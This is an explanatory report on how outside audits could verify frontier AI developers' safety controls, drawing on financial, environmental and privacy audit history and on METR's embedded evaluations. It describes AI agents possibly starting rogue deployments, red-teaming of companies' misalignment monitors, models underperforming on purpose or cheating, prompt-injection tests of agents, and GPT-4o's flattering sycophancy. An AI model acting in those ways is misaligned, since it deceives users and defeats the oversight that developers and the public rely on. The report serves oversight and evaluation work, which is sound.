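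AAL-2, which the paper recommends as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies, is the first level that resembles the audit of the monitor. The auditor reruns a sample of the company's evaluations to check that staff carried them out as described, reads release checklists and records of escalated incidents, and verifies that the model under examination is the one customers get. One example conclusion for AAL-2 is that the company followed its release procedure "for this deployment". That covers a single launch, and a Type 2 report would need a finding about every launch in the period.

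An AAL-2 auditor also has to assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. If the invented developer removed some sessions from the computing records before making the list, even a careful random sample from that list would miss them. At AAL-3, auditors would try to account for all the company's computing power, so that hidden work would show up as unexplained hardware time. They would also review major decisions as the company made them, instead of months later.

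The scale emphasizes how quickly conclusions go out of date more than a SOC 2 report does. Slow-changing areas such as safety culture would get a deep review once or twice a year. A new release or a serious incident would trigger its own review, and software would continuously monitor settings for changes. A certificate would list the model version and safeguards it depended on, and would lapse if they changed significantly. There is no agreement yet on how large a change would count as significant.

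The co-authors consider AAL-3 very difficult at present and AAL-4 infeasible. They guess that the methods might be ready in early and late 2027, respectively, if large investments began soon. AAL-4 would require proof from the hardware itself of what a company's chips had been doing, and the paper suggests it might one day be used to verify an agreement between the US and China.

Cost is a smaller obstacle. With "very high uncertainty", the paper estimates $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the top two levels. A company that spends billions on computing could easily afford any of these. People who can do the work and companies willing to let them see everything are probably scarcer than money.

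### Pairing SOC 2 with repeated tests

A SOC 2 examination covers security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, according to the accounting firm EY. It was not designed to cover AI safety on its own, so a developer could get an excellent report on all five subjects and still sell a model that helps people make weapons. The AICPA is taking comments until 15 January 2027 on a draft update to the criteria, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026), and KPMG expects the changes to cover AI.

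The AICPA's joint offering with AIUC fills part of the gap by adding a second assessment to the SOC 2 report. A company also gets a certificate under AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that AIUC launched in 2025. The standard has more than 50 controls covering security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society. The partners call the offering the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents, according to Bramwell's *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (2026).

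An AIUC-1 assessment usually takes four to eight weeks, according to *What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026), an article from the audit firm Schellman. AIUC first looks for gaps in the company's policies and safeguards and works with the company to close them. Next, it attacks the agent with realistic threats, such as instructions hidden in a web page to take control of the agent. Finally, an auditor judges whether the evidence meets the standard.

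AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate, while the audit firm collects evidence and writes the report, according to Schellman (2026), the first firm authorised to audit against AIUC-1. Sensiba (2026), an accounting firm that has since joined the scheme, says auditors review the agent's live code, settings and logs. Sensiba qualified by auditing Cresta, a customer service platform, while AIUC watched.

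The requirements quoted in CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* include third-party testing for harmful outputs at least every three months. This improves on testing once before launch because it can catch an agent that an update has made worse. However, an agent that changed the day after a test could still run for almost three months before the next one. The SOC 2 report can provide evidence that ordinary controls, such as approval of changes, kept working between tests, if it is a Type 2 report and covers the agent's systems.

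*What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* points out that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent". The company therefore decides which agent to submit and which tools and data come with it. The article also raises conflicts of interest, since AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance to certified companies. For a frontier developer, the larger limitation is that AIUC-1 certifies particular agents that businesses deploy. A certificate for a customer service agent is weak evidence about what the underlying model can do with other tools and instructions.

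### What ISO/IEC 42001 certifies

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and processes through which an organisation governs its use of AI. It applies to the whole organisation. An accredited body audits the organisation and issues a certificate that normally lasts three years, with a follow-up audit each year.

According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*, a company's own risk and impact assessments help determine which of the standard's listed controls it adopts, so two certified developers may have quite different safeguards. A developer that never seriously considered that its internal agents might sabotage research may have no control against that. The certification auditor can question how the company assessed its risks, but the standard sets no level of dangerous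 capability at which a company must stop.

Sigman describes ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1 as complementary, with the first covering the organisation and the second covering a particular use of an agent. The distinction is accurate, although Schellman sells audits against both standards. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is evidence that a developer has a working process for deciding which monitors it needs and who is responsible for them. Finding out whether a monitor reviewed the sessions in March, for example, still requires testing a sample of those sessions.

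## How reliable independent audits have been

Procedures for auditing a control assume that the auditor does the work and reports what they find. To learn how often auditors fail to do this, someone has to repeat their measurements and compare the results. Nobody appears to have done this for audits of AI safeguards, so the best evidence comes from older kinds of audit.

### The Gujarat experiment

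*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) is the strongest test of what happens when the audited party chooses and pays the auditor. Highly polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat must submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant in the study hired a private firm to visit three times a year, measure the plant's air and water pollution, and report to the state regulator.

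The formal safeguards were strict. Audit teams had to be recertified every two years and could audit no more than 15 plants a year. No firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certification. But plants typically reported paying about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

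The sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly placed about half of them in a reformed system for 2009 and 2010, and the rest carried on as before. The reform made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. The auditor's fee came from a central pool instead of from the plant. It was a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
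3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to remeasure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these visits backchecks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

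Near the end of the second year, the engineers also backchecked a sample of plants in the old system, without warning the auditors.

| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings for soot and dust that fell just under the legal limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Backcheck readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| How far auditors overstated the share of all readings within the limits | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |

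In the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for soot and dust, but only 41% met it when the engineers measured. The backchecks contradicted more than half of the favourable reports, at least 52 of every 93. Plants knew in advance when the auditor was coming, and some may have cleaned up for the visit. Most of the overstatement must still have come from the auditors, because it was about 80% smaller in the reformed system, where plants also knew when the auditor was coming.

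Some audit firms worked in both systems at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit when it worked under the reformed system, so more honest firms joining the reform can't explain the improvement. These firms could measure pollution properly, and they did so more often when the plant wasn't paying them and someone might check their readings.

The plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants in the reformed system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the old system account for part of the difference. Capping the highest 1% of readings reduces the difference to 0.11, though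 Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

The share of readings within the legal limits barely rose, because the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions in pollution and many of them stayed over the limit. Those plants had good reason to pollute less, since the regulator kept its harshest penalties for the worst polluters and had cut off water or electricity at about a tenth of the plants in the year before the study. An honest audit of an AI company might change its behavior less, because the White House Accord has no penalties.

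The experiment tested the four changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the pay had its own effect, but the researchers did not randomise that step. Gujarat's auditors sold cheap reports to hundreds of small factories, while an AI auditor would have a handful of very large clients. The conflict of interest could be worse for the AI auditor, because losing one client might cost it much of its income.

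### What inspectors find in financial audits

Financial auditing has something like a permanent system for rechecking audits. Each year, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects a selection of listed companies' audits and publishes a deficiency rate. An audit counts as deficient if the auditor signed an opinion on the company's accounts, or on its controls over them, without enough evidence to support it.

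The PCAOB's latest reports on the six largest firms came out on 13 August 2026 and cover inspections in 2025. The share of inspected audits with faults was 5% at Deloitte and at Ernst & Young, 9% at PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) and 13% at KPMG (Flook, *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*). It was 34% at BDO and 33% at Grant Thornton, the two smaller firms. Across all the firms that the PCAOB inspected, the share fell from 46% in 2023 to 39% in 2024 (Thomson Reuters, *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year*). Among the brokerage audits inspected in 2025, 66% had faults (Bloomberg Government, *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says*, 2026).

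These rates measure how often auditors did too little checking, not how often they reached the wrong conclusion. If an auditor accepts a company's revenue figure without checking enough of the contracts behind it, the audit is deficient, but the figure may still be right. The Center for Audit Quality (2026), the auditors' trade body, says that the August reports covered 312 audits, of which 13% (about 40) were deficient, and identified only one restatement, meaning that a company had to correct accounts it had already published.

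The true number of wrong accounts could be higher, since a company restates its accounts only after someone finds the mistake. Even when the accounts are right, a deficient audit gives readers little reason to believe them beyond the company's word.

The rates also don't describe audits in general. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* notes that the PCAOB focuses on selected audits and risk areas, so its results may not represent a firm's other work or be comparable from year to year.

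The latest improvement is also in some doubt. The combined rate for the Big Four (Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PwC) fell from 26% in 2023 to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), a post on Columbia Law School's Blue Sky Blog, estimates that the odds of the last drop arising by chance were 1 in 14,000, and that the earlier trend would have led to a rate of 14% to 17%. Over the same period, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises the PCAOB, replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. The post suggests that the board or the SEC removed some of the inspectors' findings, but acknowledges that this is speculation about a confidential process.

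The suspicion is reasonable but far from proven. The Big Four's rate was 12% as recently as 2020, so 8% is less unusual than the trend since 2022 makes it look. The firms may have improved, or the PCAOB may have picked easier audits or become more lenient. Outsiders can't tell which from the published rates.

### PwC's assessment of Facebook

In 2011, Facebook settled a complaint by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, that it had misled users about what outside apps could learn about them. The settlement required Facebook to have an outside assessor examine its privacy controls every two years, and Facebook chose PwC.

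PwC's report on the two years to 11 February 2017 concluded that Facebook's controls were "operating with sufficient effectiveness to provide reasonable assurance" of privacy throughout the period. But according to EPIC (2018), a privacy group that obtained a redacted copy of the report, the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested the personal data of 87 million users. Facebook had known about the harvesting since 2015 (MediaPost's *Facebook Received Positive Audit, Despite Cambridge Analytica Data Transfers*).

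This audit report gave the stronger level of assurance and covered a whole period, so a reader who knew what to look for would have found it reassuring.

The public documents don't fully explain what went wrong. PwC (2018) lists its methods as inquiry, observation and inspection or examination, which are standard. *Audit of Facebook’s privacy practices found no problems* (Los Angeles Times, 2018) noted that more than half of the 54 pages were fully redacted and that it was unclear whether Facebook had told PwC about Cambridge Analytica. PwC also based its opinion on the privacy programme as Facebook's management had described it. If that programme did little to control what outside developers did with data they already had, PwC could have found every listed control working and still missed the failure.

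In its next report, in 2019, PwC instead said that Facebook had not properly designed or carried out its control for handling privacy incidents, such as misuse of data by third parties. PwC could not finish the work, but said it would otherwise have concluded that the privacy controls were not effective enough, according to The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy*. By then the scandal was public and the FTC was investigating. It seems more likely that PwC looked harder than that the controls had got worse, because the weakness it described would have mattered just as much when Cambridge Analytica was collecting data.

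A new FTC order in 2020 brought in a new assessor for Facebook, the consulting firm Protiviti. In its first report, which covered six months, Protiviti found gaps and weaknesses and wrote that "substantial additional work is required" (MLex's *Facebook’s comprehensive privacy improvements after US FTC order had gaps and weaknesses*). Michel Protti, one of Facebook's chief privacy officers, stressed in *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment* (2021) that the FTC had approved the assessor. But according to the Daily Herald, the FTC was supposed to approve and monitor the earlier process too, so its approval alone can't explain the tougher result. William Kovacic, a former FTC commissioner, told the paper that with this kind of oversight "we've been trying to do it on the cheap".

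### Template reports

SOC 2 reports have a different problem. Dozens of software vendors now sell tools that automatically collect the evidence for an audit, and some promise results within weeks or even hours. Most vendors can't legally sign the report, so they refer clients to accounting firms, some of which sign very large numbers of reports with few staff.

Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* quotes several members of the AICPA's working group on SOC 2 who think audit quality is suffering. Terry O'Brien of the audit firm Schellman says a reader could compare any five reports from a firm that rushes its audits and find them "all exactly the same, with a different client logo". Another sign of a rushed report is that the auditor relied mainly on asking the client, which is the weakest way to test a control. The critics work for firms that compete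 with the cheap providers. Vendors of SOC 2 tools reply that their products make SOC 2 more efficient and easier to obtain.

The AICPA has since acted on the complaint. Accounting firms in the United States undergo peer review, in which other accountants check their work. According to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, SOC 2 audits with identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests across clients do not meet professional standards, because the auditor has not responded to each client's risks. A May 2026 alert warned reviewers that reading a single audit file is often not enough. If they see warning signs, such as implausibly short timelines, they may need to compare about five audits by different partners. Neither article estimates how common template reports are.

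Relying on a template would be a particular problem in an audit of an AI developer. The SOC 2 criteria do not yet cover AI safety, so a template written for a payroll company would not test whether a monitor reviewed an agent's sessions. An auditor could complete every step without checking the most important control.

### Proposed remedies

In her November 2026 criticism of the Accord, Desai describes how a developer could hire a firm to evaluate its safety controls, agree a narrow scope and get a favourable report, which customers might take as an endorsement of the whole system. She wants reports to state their scope, limits and material findings clearly. In *Frontier AI auditing*, Brundage and colleagues would also let auditors choose their own criteria and widen the scope when problems emerge. That seems the better protection, because a clear statement of scope would not have helped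 Facebook users who never saw the report.

A developer that pays its own auditor creates the conflict of interest that the Gujarat experiment measured. Desai would have assessors disclose commercial relationships before starting work, and thinks a firm should face scrutiny if it judges a control it helped design. Disclosure informs readers of the conflict but doesn't remove the incentive. Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies, and urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

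A stronger arrangement, modeled on the Gujarat experiment, would have developers pay into a common fund and an outside body set the fees and assign auditors at random. The body could also have a second firm recheck a random sample of the agent sessions or release records that the first had checked. Developers would probably resist opening their most sensitive systems to a firm they had not chosen, and there may be too few qualified firms for random assignment to work well.

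Few people have all the skills an audit needs. Desai observes that technical evaluators understand how models behave and how people attack them, while assurance professionals understand controls and evidence. Neither background, in Desai's view, qualifies someone to assess everything. Brundage and colleagues suggest joint teams and an accreditation programme with several tiers and specialties. Accreditation should help with competence, but Gujarat's auditors filed false reports even though they had to be certified and each team needed people with degrees in subjects such as chemistry and environmental engineering.

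Desai's firm sells such audits, but the evidence from Gujarat and SOC 2 supports her main argument that an outside report is worth little unless someone checks the auditor's independence and the quality of the work. She also warns that expensive audits could shut out smaller developers, and says requirements should match the risks.

Audit conclusions also go out of date. The public saw PwC's favourable report in 2018, more than a year after the period it covered had ended. Shorter audit periods, like Protiviti's six months, would help, as would the expiring certificates that Brundage and colleagues propose.

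To enforce all this, they recommend an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. This nonprofit could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have final approval of its standards. Such a body can lose much of its budget and most of its board when the politics change, as the PCAOB did. Requiring it to publish inspection results offers some protection, since outsiders could question the Big Four's sudden improvement only because the PCAOB must publish a report on each inspection.

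Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI czar, has dismissed outside assessment of AI as "pseudoscience". She writes that administration officials also distrusted the groups best placed to do the work, because many have ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters generally favour slowing AI development.

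Sacks's charge has some force where no accepted criteria exist, such as for judging whether training has made a model's aims safe. It is much weaker for a claim such as "the monitor reviewed every high-risk session within 24 hours", which a second examiner can test against the same records. An auditor who wants AI development to slow down might exaggerate problems, just as one who wants repeat business might hide them. Backchecks can reveal errors in either direction, whatever the auditor's motives.

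## What outside examiners have checked and what the law requires

An outsider needs the company's records to recheck an auditor's work, but AI companies have seldom given outsiders access to more than a model. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, write that outside evaluators have typically tested a version of the model through an API, the connection that customers' software uses. An evaluator with only API access can find out how a model responds to prompts, but not whether anyone at the company reads the alerts about its agents. Since late 2025, a few outsiders, most of them from METR, have seen more.

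### Tests before release

In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI says it has worked on testing with the US and UK government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and the security research company Pattern Labs. For o3, OpenAI gave outside assessors early versions of the model and the final launch candidates.

The British institute, AISI, tested Astra without its cyber classifiers, which an ordinary customer can't do. Government testers may also be able to use classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks. The American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of NIST. Both institutes rely on developers to give them access to models before release.

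METR lists 15 evaluations from March 2023 to September 2026. It did 12 of them in partnership with the developer. It did the other three, on models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, without the companies' involvement. Outsiders can test a model without permission once it is public, but by then the developer has already decided to release it. Under some of its earlier partnerships, METR had to submit reports to the company for review and approval.

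METR's evaluation of GPT-5 in August 2025 also drew on information about the company, which OpenAI provided by answering an "assurance checklist". According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its results were not misleading. The checklist was useful, but the answers were only self-reported. METR also had an AI system read GPT-5's reasoning, which helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose and revealed many cases of cheating.

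### Reviews of a company's own risk assessment

In a risk report, a developer uses test scores, monitoring and other evidence to support a conclusion about how dangerous its models are. An outside reviewer can check whether the conclusion follows from that evidence.

In its 2025 pilot report, Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. METR agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), for which Anthropic supplied redacted and unredacted drafts, answered written questions and let METR interview staff. METR also had the unredacted text when it reviewed the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, and it judged Anthropic's redactions against four criteria (METR, 2026). Readers of the public version can't tell whether a deleted passage matters, so it helps them to hear from a reviewer who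 has read both versions.

Anthropic argued in a report that there was very low catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. In May 2026, METR wrote that it did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion, though the risk may still have been low (METR, 2026). Much of Anthropic's evidence was private, including internal research tests, a staff survey and monitoring for signs that research was speeding up. METR states in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave this material out.

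A reviewer willing to disagree publicly is useful, but both reviews of the Opus 4.6 evidence came too late to affect Anthropic's February release of the model. METR has since published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, one in October and the other in November.

### Examining a whole company

In late 2025, METR (2025) announced that it would start assessing each company as a whole instead of one model at a time. This suits risks from internal use, which don't depend on a release.

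The first exercise ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026 and covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses whether the companies' internal AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR private information about how it used and monitored AI, and access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning.

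METR sorted the evidence into means (what harmful actions the agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether they could succeed despite the safeguards). It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust against security and monitoring. It expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

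The companies had no right to approve the public report. However, any of them could have left the exercise partway through without METR disclosing it, and each could remove or anonymise its own private information. METR noted a removal only if it judged it highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR also says it depends on good working relationships with companies and sometimes held back an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, although a customer choosing between two developers might want such comparisons.

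METR's candour about this complicates the lesson from Gujarat, where auditors reported more honestly once the factories stopped paying them. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, and by August 2026 it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But a developer can still decline to invite it back, and METR can't examine a company's internal systems without an invitation.

#### The second exercise

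From August to October 2026, METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Staff using the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. That figure is much weaker evidence because it comes from informal polls and interviews.

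The result bears on Anthropic's safety policy, which sets one of its thresholds for automated research at the point where AI has helped to double the pace of progress. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Zvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the report suggests that Anthropic has already crossed that threshold.

Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, estimates of how its models were progressing, and interviews with researchers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, says METR was completely free to form its own conclusions and that many of them match his. But he also says "we redacted a lot", to protect commercial secrets and to avoid showing other developers how to go faster (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). The redactions included some of the findings that had most influenced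 METR's conclusions about risk. There may be good reasons for the redactions, but they leave the public relying on METR's judgement without being able to check it.

#### How close this comes to a Type 2 audit

None of this work tested controls over a stated period, as a Type 2 audit does. The February–March exercise covered a stated period, but METR drew its evidence from model evaluations, information supplied by the companies, a red-teaming exercise and published documents, not from a sample of the occasions when a control should have run. The second exercise was about the pace of research and did not set out to test controls.

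METR has twice tried to get past companies' monitoring. In the first attempt, one METR employee spent three weeks testing a subset of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems. In the second, one employee each from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for detecting misaligned behaviour. METR's *Updates* dates the reports to March and October 2026 and says each exercise uncovered several new vulnerabilities.

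These exercises are good evidence about a monitor's design, but not about whether it was running at a particular time, such as the second week of January. An accountant could establish that from a sample of January's sessions, but would probably miss every vulnerability that METR found.

### Embedded evaluators

An outsider who worked inside the company for long enough could do both kinds of checking. In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to ongoing hosting of embedded evaluators, outsiders with access like an employee's. Sam Altman then promised the same kind of access at OpenAI. One company has kept its promise much more fully than the other.

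Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly question without revealing what they cover. Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish, so Anthropic seems to have accepted less control than it wanted.

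METR has the highest of three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but, like METR, can publish without Anthropic's approval. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of the August risk report, is in the lowest tier. An evaluator's tier therefore affects how much reassurance readers can take from its silence about a risk.

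On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour) and Goodfire (a company that studies the inner workings of models). The table compares Anthropic's terms for METR with the two OpenAI arrangements whose terms are clearest.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
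| Length | Continuing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Subject | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests |
| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Approved staff; Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation with anyone else | Approved researchers |
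| Limits on access | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | OpenAI can withhold information for security, intellectual property or technical reasons | OpenAI decides on any request for more access |
| What the company can keep out of the report | Narrowly defined categories of information | Confidential information, but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property, other non-public information and all results on internal-only models |

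Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so publicly. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access, which starts in early December, is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and will give its unredacted findings to the board committee that oversees safety. OpenAI covers computing costs but doesn't pay Transluce.

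METR's first task at OpenAI is to look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this is narrower than the assessment METR had proposed. A second assessment, of monitoring, depends on METR and OpenAI agreeing on its scope. Goodfire will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training runs. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

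Zvi welcomes the four projects but says they fall short of Altman's promise because none of them addresses whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which is the central question for an auditor. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports similar complaints from several AI safety researchers. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. Mother Jones objects in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI approves many of the assessors' staff. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but Transluce's account confirms that OpenAI approves staff on its team.

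OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Security screening is a reasonable condition for people who will handle unreleased models. Even so, an examiner who can speak freely only to people on a list is unlikely to hear from an engineer who knows, for example, that a monitor crashed.

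Charnock and colleagues suggest a fuller arrangement in which evaluators would work continuously, publish detailed reports at least quarterly, and cover internal monitoring, the restrictions on internal agents, and model alignment. For monitoring, they would examine whether monitors cover the important activity and reliably flag harm, and whether staff review the flags properly. If the evaluators checked all this against fixed criteria for every quarter, it would be close to a Type 2 audit. METR may have enough access at Anthropic to do this.

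### What companies do with the findings

On 18 November 2026, Stephen Casper and three co-authors published the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a study of whether AI companies act on what outsiders find. They collected 449 evaluation reports published by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 distinct findings.

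Most of those findings did not call for a response. The researchers classified 211 as adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard under the developers' own public frameworks. Of these, 179 met criteria for significant risk that the researchers had set in advance. For each of the 179, they looked for a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. A response counted only if the company had documented it publicly and explicitly attributed it to the finding.

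They found no such response for 154 of the 179 findings (86%). They also found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, with binding action in only one case.

The 86% does not show that companies ignored those findings. For example, a company might retrain a model after an evaluator reports that it will explain how to make a toxin, then announce only that the next version has "improved safety". The study would count this as no response, even if the retraining fixed the problem. A company might also keep quiet because describing a fix would help attackers, because its own staff had found the problem first, or because it thought the evaluator was wrong.

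If the researchers classified the findings correctly, at least the other 25 (14%) led to a response, and the true share could be much higher. The study can't show whether the documented responses worked. Casper, who also co-wrote the paper on embedded assessments, favours more outside scrutiny, though the study's abstract limits its main claim to public evidence.

Some follow-up is easy to trace. In October 2025, METR published the recommendations it had made about OpenAI's risk tests for its open-weight gpt-oss models, and how OpenAI responded to them. Where no such account exists, an auditor could go through the 154 findings and ask each company when it received the report, who assessed it, what changed and whether anyone repeated the test. Companies' handling of outside findings would be a good control to audit.

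### What the law requires

The EU asks for outside tests of the model around the time of release. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but a developer can use it to show that it complies with the EU AI Act. Developers that sign the safety chapter, which applies to the most capable models, agree to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models. They can skip this if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if they searched early and couldn't find a suitable evaluator. They must generally give the EU's AI Office a report on the model by the time they put it on the market.

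The Code also requires signatories to assess, at least once a year, whether they have kept to their own safety framework, including any departures since the last assessment. An audit of operating effectiveness would check the same thing, but signatories can do this assessment themselves.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, relies mainly on disclosure. According to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the law leaves companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence because they have much of the expertise, and it gives government bodies ways to verify their claims. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved,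 though a company could comply by saying that none were.

SB 53 also requires developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of risks from internal use of their models, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. As passed, the law did not require an independent audit.

Two other California bills, both introduced in 2025, dealt with the examiners themselves. SB 813 proposed that the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models, and that developers that earned a certificate get some protection in lawsuits. That protection would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, and also to look for a lenient certifier. AB 1405 proposed requiring AI auditors to enrol with the state, letting the public report their misconduct, and limiting when they could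 take jobs with companies they had audited. Neither bill tied an audit to the date of a model's release.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. *Trust but Verify* describes New York's approach as similar to and inspired by California's. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California usually allows 15 days. A state can learn from these reports that a safeguard failed, but only after the failure and only if the company noticed it.

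Illinois's SB 315, quoted by Charnock and colleagues, goes further. It requires a large developer's published framework to describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of its safeguards. Starting in 2028, the developer must also "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance" with these requirements.

An auditor can test a year of records against a precise promise in a developer's framework, but can do little with a phrase like OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize". Developers write these frameworks themselves, so the prospect of an audit gives them a reason to make fewer precise promises.

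An annual audit also won't be timed to releases. If a developer's audit covers each calendar year, a model could launch in February 2028 and the auditor might not report on the controls around it until early 2029.

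## What recent releases and incidents show

In April 2025, after good test results, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update three days later. That case and several from the summer of 2026 are unusually well documented, mostly by the companies themselves. The public accounts contain no mention of an earlier outside audit of the controls involved, so claims about what one would have found are inferences.

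### GPT-4o and the testers' doubts

An update made GPT-4o sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

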